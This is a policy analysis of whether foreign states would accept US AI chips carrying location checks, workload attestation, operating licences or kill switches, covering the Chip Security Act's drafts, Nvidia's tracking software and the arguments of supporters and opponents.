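# Would states accept AI hardware with built-in governance mechanisms?

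## What would be built into the chips, and who would control it

AI chips are processors for the huge numbers of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, called graphics processing units (GPUs). A built-in governance mechanism is a feature that lets someone other than the owner check or limit a chip's use. It can be in the chip itself, in its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it), or in other software that its maker requires. Since 2025, a group of American lawmakers has tried to make one such mechanism, a check on each chip's location, a condition of export. Some researchers want chips that also prove what work they do, and at least one congressman wants chips that will not run without a licence. These mechanisms would give information, and perhaps control, to the supplier state, meaning the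 state whose law governs the chip's maker, which is nearly always the United States here. The buyer states, which import the chips or have companies that do, could accept the mechanisms, refuse the chips, or buy them while building a supply of their own.

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips to keep China and other adversaries from developing advanced AI with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, smugglers often route chips through a shell company in a country outside the controls. In one case, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Most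 diverted chips go to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" this way through 2025, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The range is wide because the low end is based on indictments and press investigations, while the rest is an estimate of undetected diversion. Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to Congress at the start of December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

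### Location verification

The mildest mechanism checks whether a chip could be somewhere it should not be. Each chip carries a secret cryptographic key that its owner cannot read. A server at a known location, often called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and records how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, and officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", as the researcher Erich Grunewald put it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Satellite positioning would not work here, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

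The greatest possible distance between a chip and a server is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of the signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, a signed reply within that time rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is more than 1,800 km away, and the mainland behind it. Cheating by sending the signal by radio, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, would add only another 500 km. If the server is in Hanoi, the same reply time doesn't show whether the chip is in China, because much of southern China is within 1,000 km. To rule China out, the reply would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond, and ordinary networks may not be that fast.

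Congestion and indirect cabling can slow a reply and make the chip look further away than it is, but no owner can make a reply arrive faster than physics allows. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow or missing reply is weak evidence of anything, because the owner may have diverted the chip or merely unplugged it. The serious way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and load it into an ordinary computer near the landmark. That computer can then answer for the chip while the chip itself is shipped elsewhere, for example to Shenzhen.

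The supplier state learns from the location check roughly where a chip is, and that it is switched on and connected. It learns nothing about the data on the chip and cannot use the check to stop the chip from being used. Control over the information depends on who runs the landmark servers and who keeps the list of where each chip belongs. The buyer can monitor its own network and see that only a short challenge and a short reply are exchanged. But it cannot easily check the firmware that produces the reply, which is closed and signed by the maker. Whoever can sign a firmware update that adds a location check could also sign one that adds something else. The maker already has that power over every foreign buyer of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, even without a governance mechanism in the chips, and the location check adds rather little to it.

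Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods of tracking chips for enforcement in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They judged pings, other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, inspections by mail or video, and visits by inspectors on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They recommended a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up the leads it produces. Pings cost less than visits and scale better as the number of chips grows. They proposed that regulators let each responsible company choose its own method at first, and set a standard only after a testing period. They also proposed that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

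CSET described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a somewhat different impression, estimating that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two are probably costing different things, since a system with inspectors in the field would be much more expensive than software alone. CSET was also less enthusiastic about the benefits than most advocates are. It expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it sees "significant shortcomings" that limit the net value and thinks the debate has neglected them.

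A location check shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A data centre's chips could all pass the check while someone in another country rents them over the internet. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

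### Attestation of workloads

To catch remote use, a supplier state would need some information about what the chips are computing. Attestation could provide it. This is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, software or work, which an outsider can check. The simpler part, attesting to identity and software, is already in commercial use. When the chip starts, a small protected processor inside it computes a fingerprint of the firmware and signs it. A cloud customer can then compare that fingerprint with the one the maker published to check for tampering.

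Attesting the workload goes further, and for export control it remains a proposal. While running, the chip would record, for example, how many calculations it has done, how many other chips it exchanges data with, and periodic fingerprints of the AI model in its memory. The chip would sign this record, and the owner would pass it to a verifier. The verifier would compare it with what the owner had declared, such as that the cluster answers customers' questions and is not training a large new model. This comparison is the hard part, because the verifier needs something to match the fingerprints against. The owner must either hand over the code and model for a spot check or let a machine that both sides trust do the checking.

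As with a location check, the signing key sits in the chip and the maker vouches for it. But the supplier state would learn much more than it would from a location check. It would see what kind of work a foreign company or ministry does, on what scale, and perhaps when the work began, though it still could not stop the work directly. A buyer can insist on an open format and read each report before it is sent. That helps, but many digital signatures contain random-looking bits in which a dishonest designer could hide a message, so a careful buyer would also want to examine the design of the signing circuit. This problem is the starting point for several proposals for shared control, in which buyer and supplier can both inspect a mechanism and neither can use it alone.

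### Operating licences

An operating licence lets the supplier state control whether a chip can run, rather than only monitor it. An issuer writes a short file that names a chip, an expiry date and perhaps a limit on the amount of computing, and signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in a form its owner cannot change. At start-up, and at intervals afterwards, the chip uses this key to check the signature and compares the expiry date with a clock or a usage counter that the owner cannot reset. The chip runs while the licence is valid and slows down or stops once it has lapsed.

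Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, is the main advocate in Congress of building such controls into hardware. In spring 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to keep chips from booting up without a proper export licence. By November 2026 he was planning a bill for the new year under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and would be checked before they could connect (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

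Whoever holds the issuer's private key decides which data centres can keep working. The key could belong to the chip maker under government orders, to BIS, or to a joint body. At each renewal the issuer learns at least that a given chip is still in use, and it can also require a location reply or a workload report before granting the next licence. The buyer can read the licence and see what day it expires, but cannot issue a new one. Shorter licences give the supplier more leverage. A five-year licence covers much of a chip's useful life, so the supplier can threaten little by withholding renewal. A weekly licence would let Washington idle a foreign data centre within seven days by not renewing it.

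### Kill switches

A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. When the chip receives a command, it checks the signature and shuts down if the signature is valid. The switch gives the holder of the signing key no information, so the holder would need other sources to know which chips to disable. The holder can stop any chip the command reaches, immediately and without warning.

A kill switch is the fastest of these mechanisms, but an operating licence may be stronger against an owner who expects trouble. A kill switch works only if the shutdown command reaches the chips, so an army that runs them on an isolated network is fairly safe from it. Under an operating licence, chips stop working unless the licence is renewed, so isolating them would block renewal and they would shut down when the current licence expired. A defence ministry comparing the two proposals might therefore object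 more to the licence.

Inspection is weakest against hidden switches. A buyer can test a switch that the maker has announced but cannot test for a hidden one, because a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a circuit or a few lines of firmware could stay inactive for years until triggered. Such a switch is a backdoor, a way into a device that its owner does not know of or control. In 2025, Chinese regulators raised the suspicion that Nvidia's chips contained backdoors, and even an honest declaration by the maker cannot fully remove such a suspicion.

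### The Chip Security Act

Congress has so far focused on the location of chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It covered high-performance AI chips in two export control classes, and its location mechanisms could include periodic check-ins with a server, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

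The bill's verification requirement became looser as the text was revised. Under an amendment text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), dated 29 August, a chip would need a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export, within a year of enactment. In the committee's text of March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. On-site audits now count as a mechanism, and the Commerce Department chooses among the options. Rehman, who claims no legal training, fairly points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, and an owner who can guess the date of a visit can move the evidence first.

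Representative Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the House bill, offered a third version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The Commerce Department would first assess possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. The deadline for a requirement is the same as before. The committee's version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the department's own report. If the department recommended audits and company paperwork, it could apparently satisfy the law without pinging any chips. (The "attestations" in this text are statements by firms that their chips are all accounted for, not signed reports from the chips.)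 The assessment would also look for ways to detect illegal access, including by remote users, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

Some of the June provisions would directly affect foreign buyers. The rules would apply only to exported chips, so buyers abroad would face a condition that their American competitors would not. Commerce could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. It would have to explain how the rules work in countries whose laws require data to stay within their borders. The closest the bill comes to offering buyers something in return is allowing Commerce's report to recommend looser export controls for chips that carry a mechanism.

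The proposal also addresses the risk that buyers will switch to foreign chips. Commerce would assess each year how foreign chips compare with American ones, and it could waive the requirements if it made three findings. It would have to find that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness, that they run against national security, and that its existing powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. Buyers would presumably have switched before Commerce could gather the evidence for a waiver.

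People on both sides misread the Act's clause on kill switches. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. But the wording it quotes says only that the Act may not be construed as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip refuse to work outside a set area). The June version is narrower still: "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require such a mechanism. The Commerce Secretary is therefore not obliged to demand a kill switch, but the clause does not prohibit one. A Secretary who wanted one would need to find the authority somewhere, and the same list of clauses leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export control law untouched. After two years, the Secretary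 may also require "enhanced" mechanisms, though a court might not count a kill switch among these, since the definition is mostly about showing where a chip has or has not gone. The clause also doesn't stop Nvidia from building a kill switch voluntarily, and it gives foreign governments no promise that the United States won't require one under another law.

The Act's fate is tied to the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reviews the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. Newsroom America reported that in mid-November senators were considering the Act as one of three chip-security bills for their version. Negotiations were continuing when Rehman wrote on 18 November 2026, with the final text due in December. The location requirement was still a proposal then, and it was unclear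 which of its versions, if any, would survive.

### What Nvidia already does

Nvidia has meanwhile introduced a tracking requirement without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers use to monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to the press that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. It declined to say whether that could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first hearing, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance overhaul is a shift from the company's earlier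 opposition to tighter controls.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a modest number compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China, even allowing for the difference in units. The new rule also leaves out foreign buyers that are not neoclouds. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the tool helps to detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop" it. Foreign neoclouds, however, now have to decide whether to accept such a mechanism, because they will have to run an American company's location software for the benefit of American auditors or look for other chips.

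Whether Nvidia could do more is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so the claim rests on an interested party's memory of a conversation. His account does fit the other evidence. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and according to Transformer, Nvidia itself says its GPUs can gather the necessary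 data. Foster is probably right that the location check, at least, is feasible. None of these people were talking about workload attestation or expiring licences, which are harder to engineer and would draw stronger objections from buyers.

### What "accept" could mean

People who argue over whether states would accept such chips often mean different things by "accept". In the least demanding sense, a government accepts the chips if it lets its companies import them, which sales figures will show. But where no other supplier can deliver comparable chips in quantity, sales may show little except that the buyer had no choice.

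A government can also allow the chips in sensitive systems, such as its military and intelligence networks, its power grid, and the cloud services that hold its citizens' records. Procurement rules and security reviews show whether it does. Its decision will probably depend heavily on the mechanism. It is likely to object less to a chip that reveals a government data centre's approximate location, which may not be secret, than to one that needs a licence another government can decline to renew during a crisis.

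In the most demanding sense, acceptance means forgoing a domestic substitute, so the state does not spend money to escape the arrangement later. Whether a state is doing this shows in its subsidies, in orders that favour local designers and in the building of chip factories, and may take years to become clear. American officials who hope that built-in mechanisms will give them lasting influence need this kind of acceptance, while a chip maker can do well for some time on purchases alone. In the same budget year, a government could buy location-reporting GPUs for its commercial clouds, bar them from its defence ministry and pay a local firm to design their replacement.

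## The case that states would accept the chips

The people who predict that foreign buyers would accept location-reporting chips are mostly in Washington, arguing with other Americans. Chip makers and trade associations warn that tracking would reduce US export sales, and supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it would increase them. The supporters make their claims about buyers largely as part of that reply, and no buyer government is among those making them. Their arguments are fairly persuasive for the location check, but most are much weaker for an operating licence or a kill switch.

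### When the alternative is no chip

A buyer in a country that Washington distrusts may have to choose between a chip that reports its location and no chip at all. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't reliably tell who holds a chip after export, so it restricts whole groups of countries instead of the particular companies that smuggle. Blacklists don't help much, because anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. Smugglers can also fool inspectors, as one did by installing 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre for them to see, then shipping the chips to China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025)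 estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from just three reported cases, more than twice the $55 million a year that BIS had for all its export enforcement.

Honest buyers suffer from the suspicion that chips will be smuggled. In 2022 the controls on AI chips covered China and a few other countries under arms embargoes. By January 2025 they covered all but 18 countries in some form, according to Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The January 2025 rule is no longer in effect, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* notes, but the suspicion behind it remains. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 20 March 2026, Cotton and Huizenga, the Act's two lead sponsors, listed recent cases (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Singapore had raided more than 20 locations, and a smuggling ring had sent Nvidia chips to China through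 Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors had charged employees of the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in a scheme whose members moved labels from real servers to dummies. A law-abiding cloud company in Kuala Lumpur could reasonably fear that Washington will restrict all of Malaysia because of other companies' conduct.

The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that BIS faces an "impossible choice" without location checks. It can restrict exports broadly and push buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and let smugglers take a share. With the checks, BIS could approve more sales at less risk, and buyers in suspect countries would get chips it would otherwise refuse them. Cotton and Huizenga likewise told the Commerce Secretary that such methods would "open new markets".

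Burga's proposal shows how the bargain could work. Under the January 2025 rules, a company in a partly restricted country could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $42.5 million, each year without a licence. Burga would have cut this limit to 200 for companies in less trusted countries, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, but kept it at 1,700 for chips that BIS certified as secure. A tamper-resistant location check could have been enough for certification. A Malaysian company that wanted to import 1,000 chips without a licence would presumably have chosen certified ones.

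This offers the buyer little, however. Burga acknowledges that the plan removes no existing controls and only tightens them for less secure chips. CNAS suggested that BIS presume approval for location-verified chips going to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and presume denial for the rest, but those countries already had a presumption of approval. In both plans, the verified chip becomes attractive because Washington makes the ordinary one harder to get. That would probably produce sales but might not produce much goodwill, and a government that accepted the chips on these terms would have a reason to look for another supplier. Burga notes that other versions could loosen controls for secure chips. The new markets the Act's sponsors have in mind depend on something like that, but the Act does not require Commerce to loosen them.

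Whether a government welcomes the checks would also depend on what they are likely to find. A government with little smuggling could use the results to dispel suspicion, but one that tolerates smuggling would be supplying evidence against itself, because CNAS wants to use the results to target export bans and sanctions at the countries and companies responsible.

In principle the argument also covers operating licences, since a chip that needs a foreign licence is still more useful than no chip. CNAS expects that combining licences with location checks could allow sales to countries where the risk of illegal re-export would otherwise be too high. But the argument holds only while the buyer has no other supplier. It also doesn't apply to China or Russia, because Burga would not sell secured chips to either, on the grounds that a determined state might defeat the mechanism.

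### What the location check reveals

The supporters' second argument is that pings reveal little private information. According to the Center for AI Safety, a ping reveals only a chip's location, to within about 50 miles. The Center compares this with the power and temperature readings that the industry already collects for each GPU. Those readings can show when a company is training a model, which is commercially much more sensitive than the region its data centre is in.

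The comparison works well for how sensitive the data is, but less well for who sees it. The Center for AI Safety describes data that companies like Nvidia collect on their customers, but its examples are readings that chip operators take from their own machines with tools that Nvidia promotes. A data centre in Jakarta that monitors its own power use is in a different position from one that reports to an American company. The Center for AI Safety replies that the location data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June 2026 version of the bill would let Commerce keep its own record of where exported chips are and who is using them.

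The Center for AI Safety points out that data centres cut off from the internet could comply through on-site audits instead of pings, an option meant to reassure secure facilities. But a foreign defence ministry might well prefer pings, since an auditor in the building could see much more than a ping to a server in Singapore would reveal. BIS would also have reason to prefer pings, because of their cost. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET says that his team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

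Companies that sell tracking have a commercial interest in the bill. American Security Fund and GeoComply (2026), in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology*, urged Congress to pass it, noting that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges already check their customers' locations to comply with American sanctions. GeoComply sells location checks, and its *Location verification for export controls* markets them for the purpose the bill would create. If BIS hired an outside company to run the servers, as CSET recommends, GeoComply would be an obvious candidate. Its technical claims may still be right, since CSET also judged the system feasible.

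The privacy argument does not apply to the stronger mechanisms. Workload attestation would reveal information about what the chips are running, which supporters say a ping does not reveal. Buyers would object to a kill switch because a foreigner could turn off their chips, and evidence that the mechanism collects little data would not address that objection.

### Locks that buyers already live with

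Many buyers already own devices with similar controls. CNAS notes that iPhones block unauthorised applications, Google remotely checks its data-centre chips for tampering, and many video games use a security chip to stop cheating. Some chip companies also sell "operating licenses" that let them remotely deactivate certain features. AI Frontiers adds that a stolen iPhone can be disabled remotely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks the location of its own AI chips to protect them against theft.

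The examples show that the technology works and that customers don't object to it as such. They are weaker evidence about states, because most of these controls serve the owner. Alphabet tracks its own chips, and phone owners want thieves locked out. The iPhone's block on applications is a closer parallel, since Apple sets the rule and the owner has to accept it. Huge numbers of consumers do, but they can buy another phone if they become unhappy with Apple. A government whose chips stopped working might lose its tax system or its military planning for months.

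A CNAS working paper co-written by Burga says that an operating licence does not imply "an at-will remote shutdown capability", and explicitly does not advocate one. Issuing a licence could also require several governments and companies to agree. These features would make a licence easier to accept, particularly a long one, though the supplier could still refuse to renew it. But Burga's draft rule gives "revoking an operating license" as one way to slow down chips, especially if someone moves them to a forbidden country, so a buyer would want to know whether its licence could be revoked.

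A cautious government would also judge the location check partly by what it expects to follow. The check itself is mild, as supporters say, but their own plans for further controls weaken their case. CNAS says the scheme "could later be extended" with operating licences and limits on how many chips can work together at high speed, and Foster's planned bill would introduce the licences.

### Chips too good to forgo

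A buyer that dislikes the mechanism may still accept the chips if it decides it has no good substitute. The Center for AI Safety says that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make only 200,000 of them a year, while Chinese companies wanted an estimated 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market. It adds that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed, and that Huawei's founder admits his chips are a generation behind. CNAS counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, and only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips.

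For third countries, the production figures matter more than the comparisons of quality. If Huawei could meet only a ninth of Chinese demand for one Nvidia model, it had few chips to spare for Indonesia or Brazil. The Center for AI Safety also cites America's 75% share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but this measures who controls the computers and is weak evidence of whose chips a foreign government could buy. All these figures are from 2025 or earlier, which is old for this industry, so a government choosing a supplier in late 2026 would need newer ones.

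This argument is in some tension with the first. If American chips were too good to give up, broad export limits could not push buyers towards China, and the Center for AI Safety would have one less reason to want an alternative to those limits. But both arguments can be true over different periods. A buyer may have no substitute this year and a decent one in five years, partly because restrictions encouraged someone to build it.

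The chips' quality is the only argument for acceptance that applies to every mechanism, including a kill switch. A country that badly needs the chips will accept many restrictions to get them. But the more a country relies on them, the more it would lose if they were switched off, so their quality is also a reason to fear a kill switch.

### One buyer's choice

Suppose, for illustration, that American chips are worth 100 a year to a country and the next best chips are worth 60. The American chips have a mechanism that Washington could use to stop them, and a cut-off would cost the country 300. The expected annual loss is the annual risk of a cut-off multiplied by 300.

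At a risk of 5% a year, the expected loss is 15, so the American chips are worth 85 net and the country buys them. At a risk of 15%, the expected loss is 45 and the chips are worth 55, so the country takes the alternative, which is worth 60. The country is indifferent at a risk of about 13%, where the expected loss (the risk multiplied by 300) equals the American chips' advantage of 40.

If the country could not get the next best chips either, its only alternative to the American ones would be no chips, and it would accept any risk up to 33%. The supporters' first argument therefore matters a great deal when it holds. The location check instead reduces what the country would lose in a dispute. It cannot stop chips that are already running, so the country would lose only new deliveries and support. If that loss were 100 instead of 300, the country would buy at any risk below 40%. Washington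 can already withhold deliveries of ordinary chips, so the check would account for little of this risk. A licence that nobody could revoke before a fixed date would fall somewhere in between, because the buyer would have time to find replacements.

A larger American advantage wouldn't necessarily persuade the country to accept the chips. If the next best chips were worth only 40, the American advantage would rise from 40 to 60. But if the country then came to depend more heavily on American chips, and the loss from a cut-off rose to 450, it would still refuse them at any cut-off risk above 13%. The example also favors the rival supplier, which might be Chinese, by assuming that it would never cut anyone off.

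Supporters think they know the first two numbers, or at least that the gap between them is wide, and their figures on Huawei's output and Chinese models support this. They are also confident, with good reason, that a location check adds almost nothing to the risk of a cut-off. They say much less about how large that risk already is, or how much harm a cut-off would do. Both depend on a country's relations with Washington and on what it runs on the chips, so its own officials would have to estimate them. Two governments could agree about the quality of Nvidia's chips and still make opposite decisions about a licensed chip, because one put the risk of a cut-off at 5% and the other at 15%.

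## The case that states would refuse them and build their own

Opponents of built-in mechanisms think foreign governments already worry about an American cut-off, and would worry more if the chips carried a feature Washington had demanded. Most opponents, like most supporters, are Americans predicting what foreigners will do, and many represent companies that sell chips. They tend to treat several claims as one: that attackers could exploit the mechanism, that Washington could extend it later, that rivals could advertise chips without it, and that each purchase makes the buyer more dependent on a state that might use the mechanism. These claims need separate answers because some apply much less to a location check than to an operating licence.

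### A way in for attackers

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes the security argument bluntly. It was published in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned the safety of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says its GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a way to disable them remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Engineers normally protect a system with several layers so that no single failure brings it down. With a kill switch, one stolen key or one flaw could stop every chip that has the switch, and owners cannot remove it from the hardware. Nvidia compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

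The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, extends the argument to location checks. Chip makers sell the same products to American and allied agencies, so an attacker who learned to exploit the check might find out where a military's chips are, or use the check as an entry point for disabling them. Older chips would keep their flaws even after the standard was updated. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, similarly fears that tracking would reveal the locations of sensitive sites.

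This is a strong argument against kill switches, and nearly as strong against operating licences, because a thief with the right key could idle other people's data centres. It is weaker against pings, because an attacker who impersonated a landmark server would get back only a signed reply and a delay, which give a rough distance. To do more harm, the attacker would need a bug in the firmware that handles the request, and that firmware already handles far more complicated messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that adding location to the data that chips already transmit takes little technical change. Nvidia's post doesn't discuss location checks for GPUs. In it, Nvidia approves of monitoring software that customers use with "knowledge and consent", but its own rule of November 2026 makes such software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, who will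 know about it but won't have much choice about consenting.

The industry also wants proof of feasibility before any mandate. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before it legislated, Transformer reported. The Action Fund calls the demand for validation at global scale a catch-22, presumably because validating a system at that scale requires deploying it. The June 2026 version of the bill partly meets the trade groups' request by requiring the Commerce Department to assess possible mechanisms before writing any rules.

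A foreign government, however, may worry less about outside hackers than about the key's rightful holder, which for a licence or a kill switch could be the United States. Good engineering can make a key harder to steal, but it doesn't stop the rightful holder from using it.

### What Washington might add later

The Senate bill of May 2025 would have required exporters to verify chips' locations within 180 days. Meanwhile, the Commerce and Defense Departments would have studied further mechanisms, which, according to CSIS, the government could have made compulsory within two years. The study would have covered "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The bill only ordered a study of these methods, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy goes too far when it concludes from this clause that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. But the group is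 right that Washington had plenty of designs to choose from. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND had proposed chips that do a limited amount of processing per licence and chips that can communicate only with an approved set of others.

In March 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, objected to another possible extension, the "workload verification methods" raised in the newest draft of the Chip Security Act. ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even alluding to such methods would alarm governments and companies in friendly countries. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy had already described workload checks as part of the original bill's study, although ITI presents them as a new danger. Because the idea has lasted through at least two drafts, foreign buyers have more reason to take it seriously.

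Supporters reply that the bill requires no kill switch and postpones the more intrusive mechanisms until after a study. Both points are correct, but they describe only what the law would demand at first. A government planning a data centre also has to consider what the law might demand in five years. No clause can fully reassure it, because a later Congress can repeal the clause.

Congress might not need to act. Kellerman suggests in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the US government could subpoena location data from exporters, and that in wartime it could plausibly order them to disable chips remotely. If the chips had no disabling function, the maker would have to add one through a firmware update, which a wary owner could decline to install. A compulsory location check might weaken that defence, because if Commerce accepted replies only from chips with current firmware, owners would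 have to keep installing whatever the maker signed. None of the bill's versions described so far includes this requirement, but regulators tend to settle such details later.

On the other hand, Congress could require kill switches in the next generation of chips without first passing a location law. A location law would mainly make that requirement easier to introduce, because the servers, the chip register and the officials in charge would already exist. Buyers who object to kill switches could refuse the new chips if they had another source.

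A government ordering chips in December 2026 could not tell whether even the first step, location tracking, would happen. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Location tracking is only one of those measures, so a couple could pass without it.

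### Chips sold as tracker-free

ITI predicts that if the Act passed, Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". Allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that they might perceive as more private and reliable. TechNet argues that even if no user data left a country, the "mere perception" of American visibility into its computing could lead its government to require locally controlled alternatives or set up a national computing programme that excludes American suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) also warns that "complex, costly, and unproven" features could undermine global trust in American chips.

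CSIS expects Beijing to portray even limited tracking as American overreach, both to justify its own investment in chips and to make nonaligned countries doubt American suppliers. Chinese state media were already criticizing the idea about three months after Cotton introduced his bill. In *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), the state broadcaster CGTN told an international audience that the bill threatened global supply chains, and that tracking mechanisms had "reportedly already been found" in some American exports.

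CSIS also thinks that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain by appearing neutral, and compares the situation to some American allies' second thoughts about buying the F-35 fighter jet. But it names no actual chip here. A neutral supplier is of little use to a buyer unless it can deliver something comparable, and Transformer judged in 2025 that even Huawei was far behind in quality and scale.

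A rival would also struggle to prove that its chips are tracking-free. Buyers can't rule out a hidden switch in a Chinese chip any more than in an American one, and TechNet itself acknowledges that security concerns about Chinese technology remain high. The claim might persuade a government that distrusts Washington more than Beijing, or one that thinks both are equally likely to spy on it and prefers the cheaper chip, but it would probably do little to persuade Japan.

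A more ordinary selling point for chips without these mechanisms could be less paperwork. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so an honest owner might have to keep explaining why some had not responded to a location check. Hoefer expects the burden to fall mostly on such companies, while experienced smugglers carry on. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* responds that companies could choose the method that suits them, including physical checks. That was true of the bill as introduced, but under the committee's March 2026 text, Commerce chooses the method. In any case, a country is unlikely to build its own chip industry just to avoid some audits.

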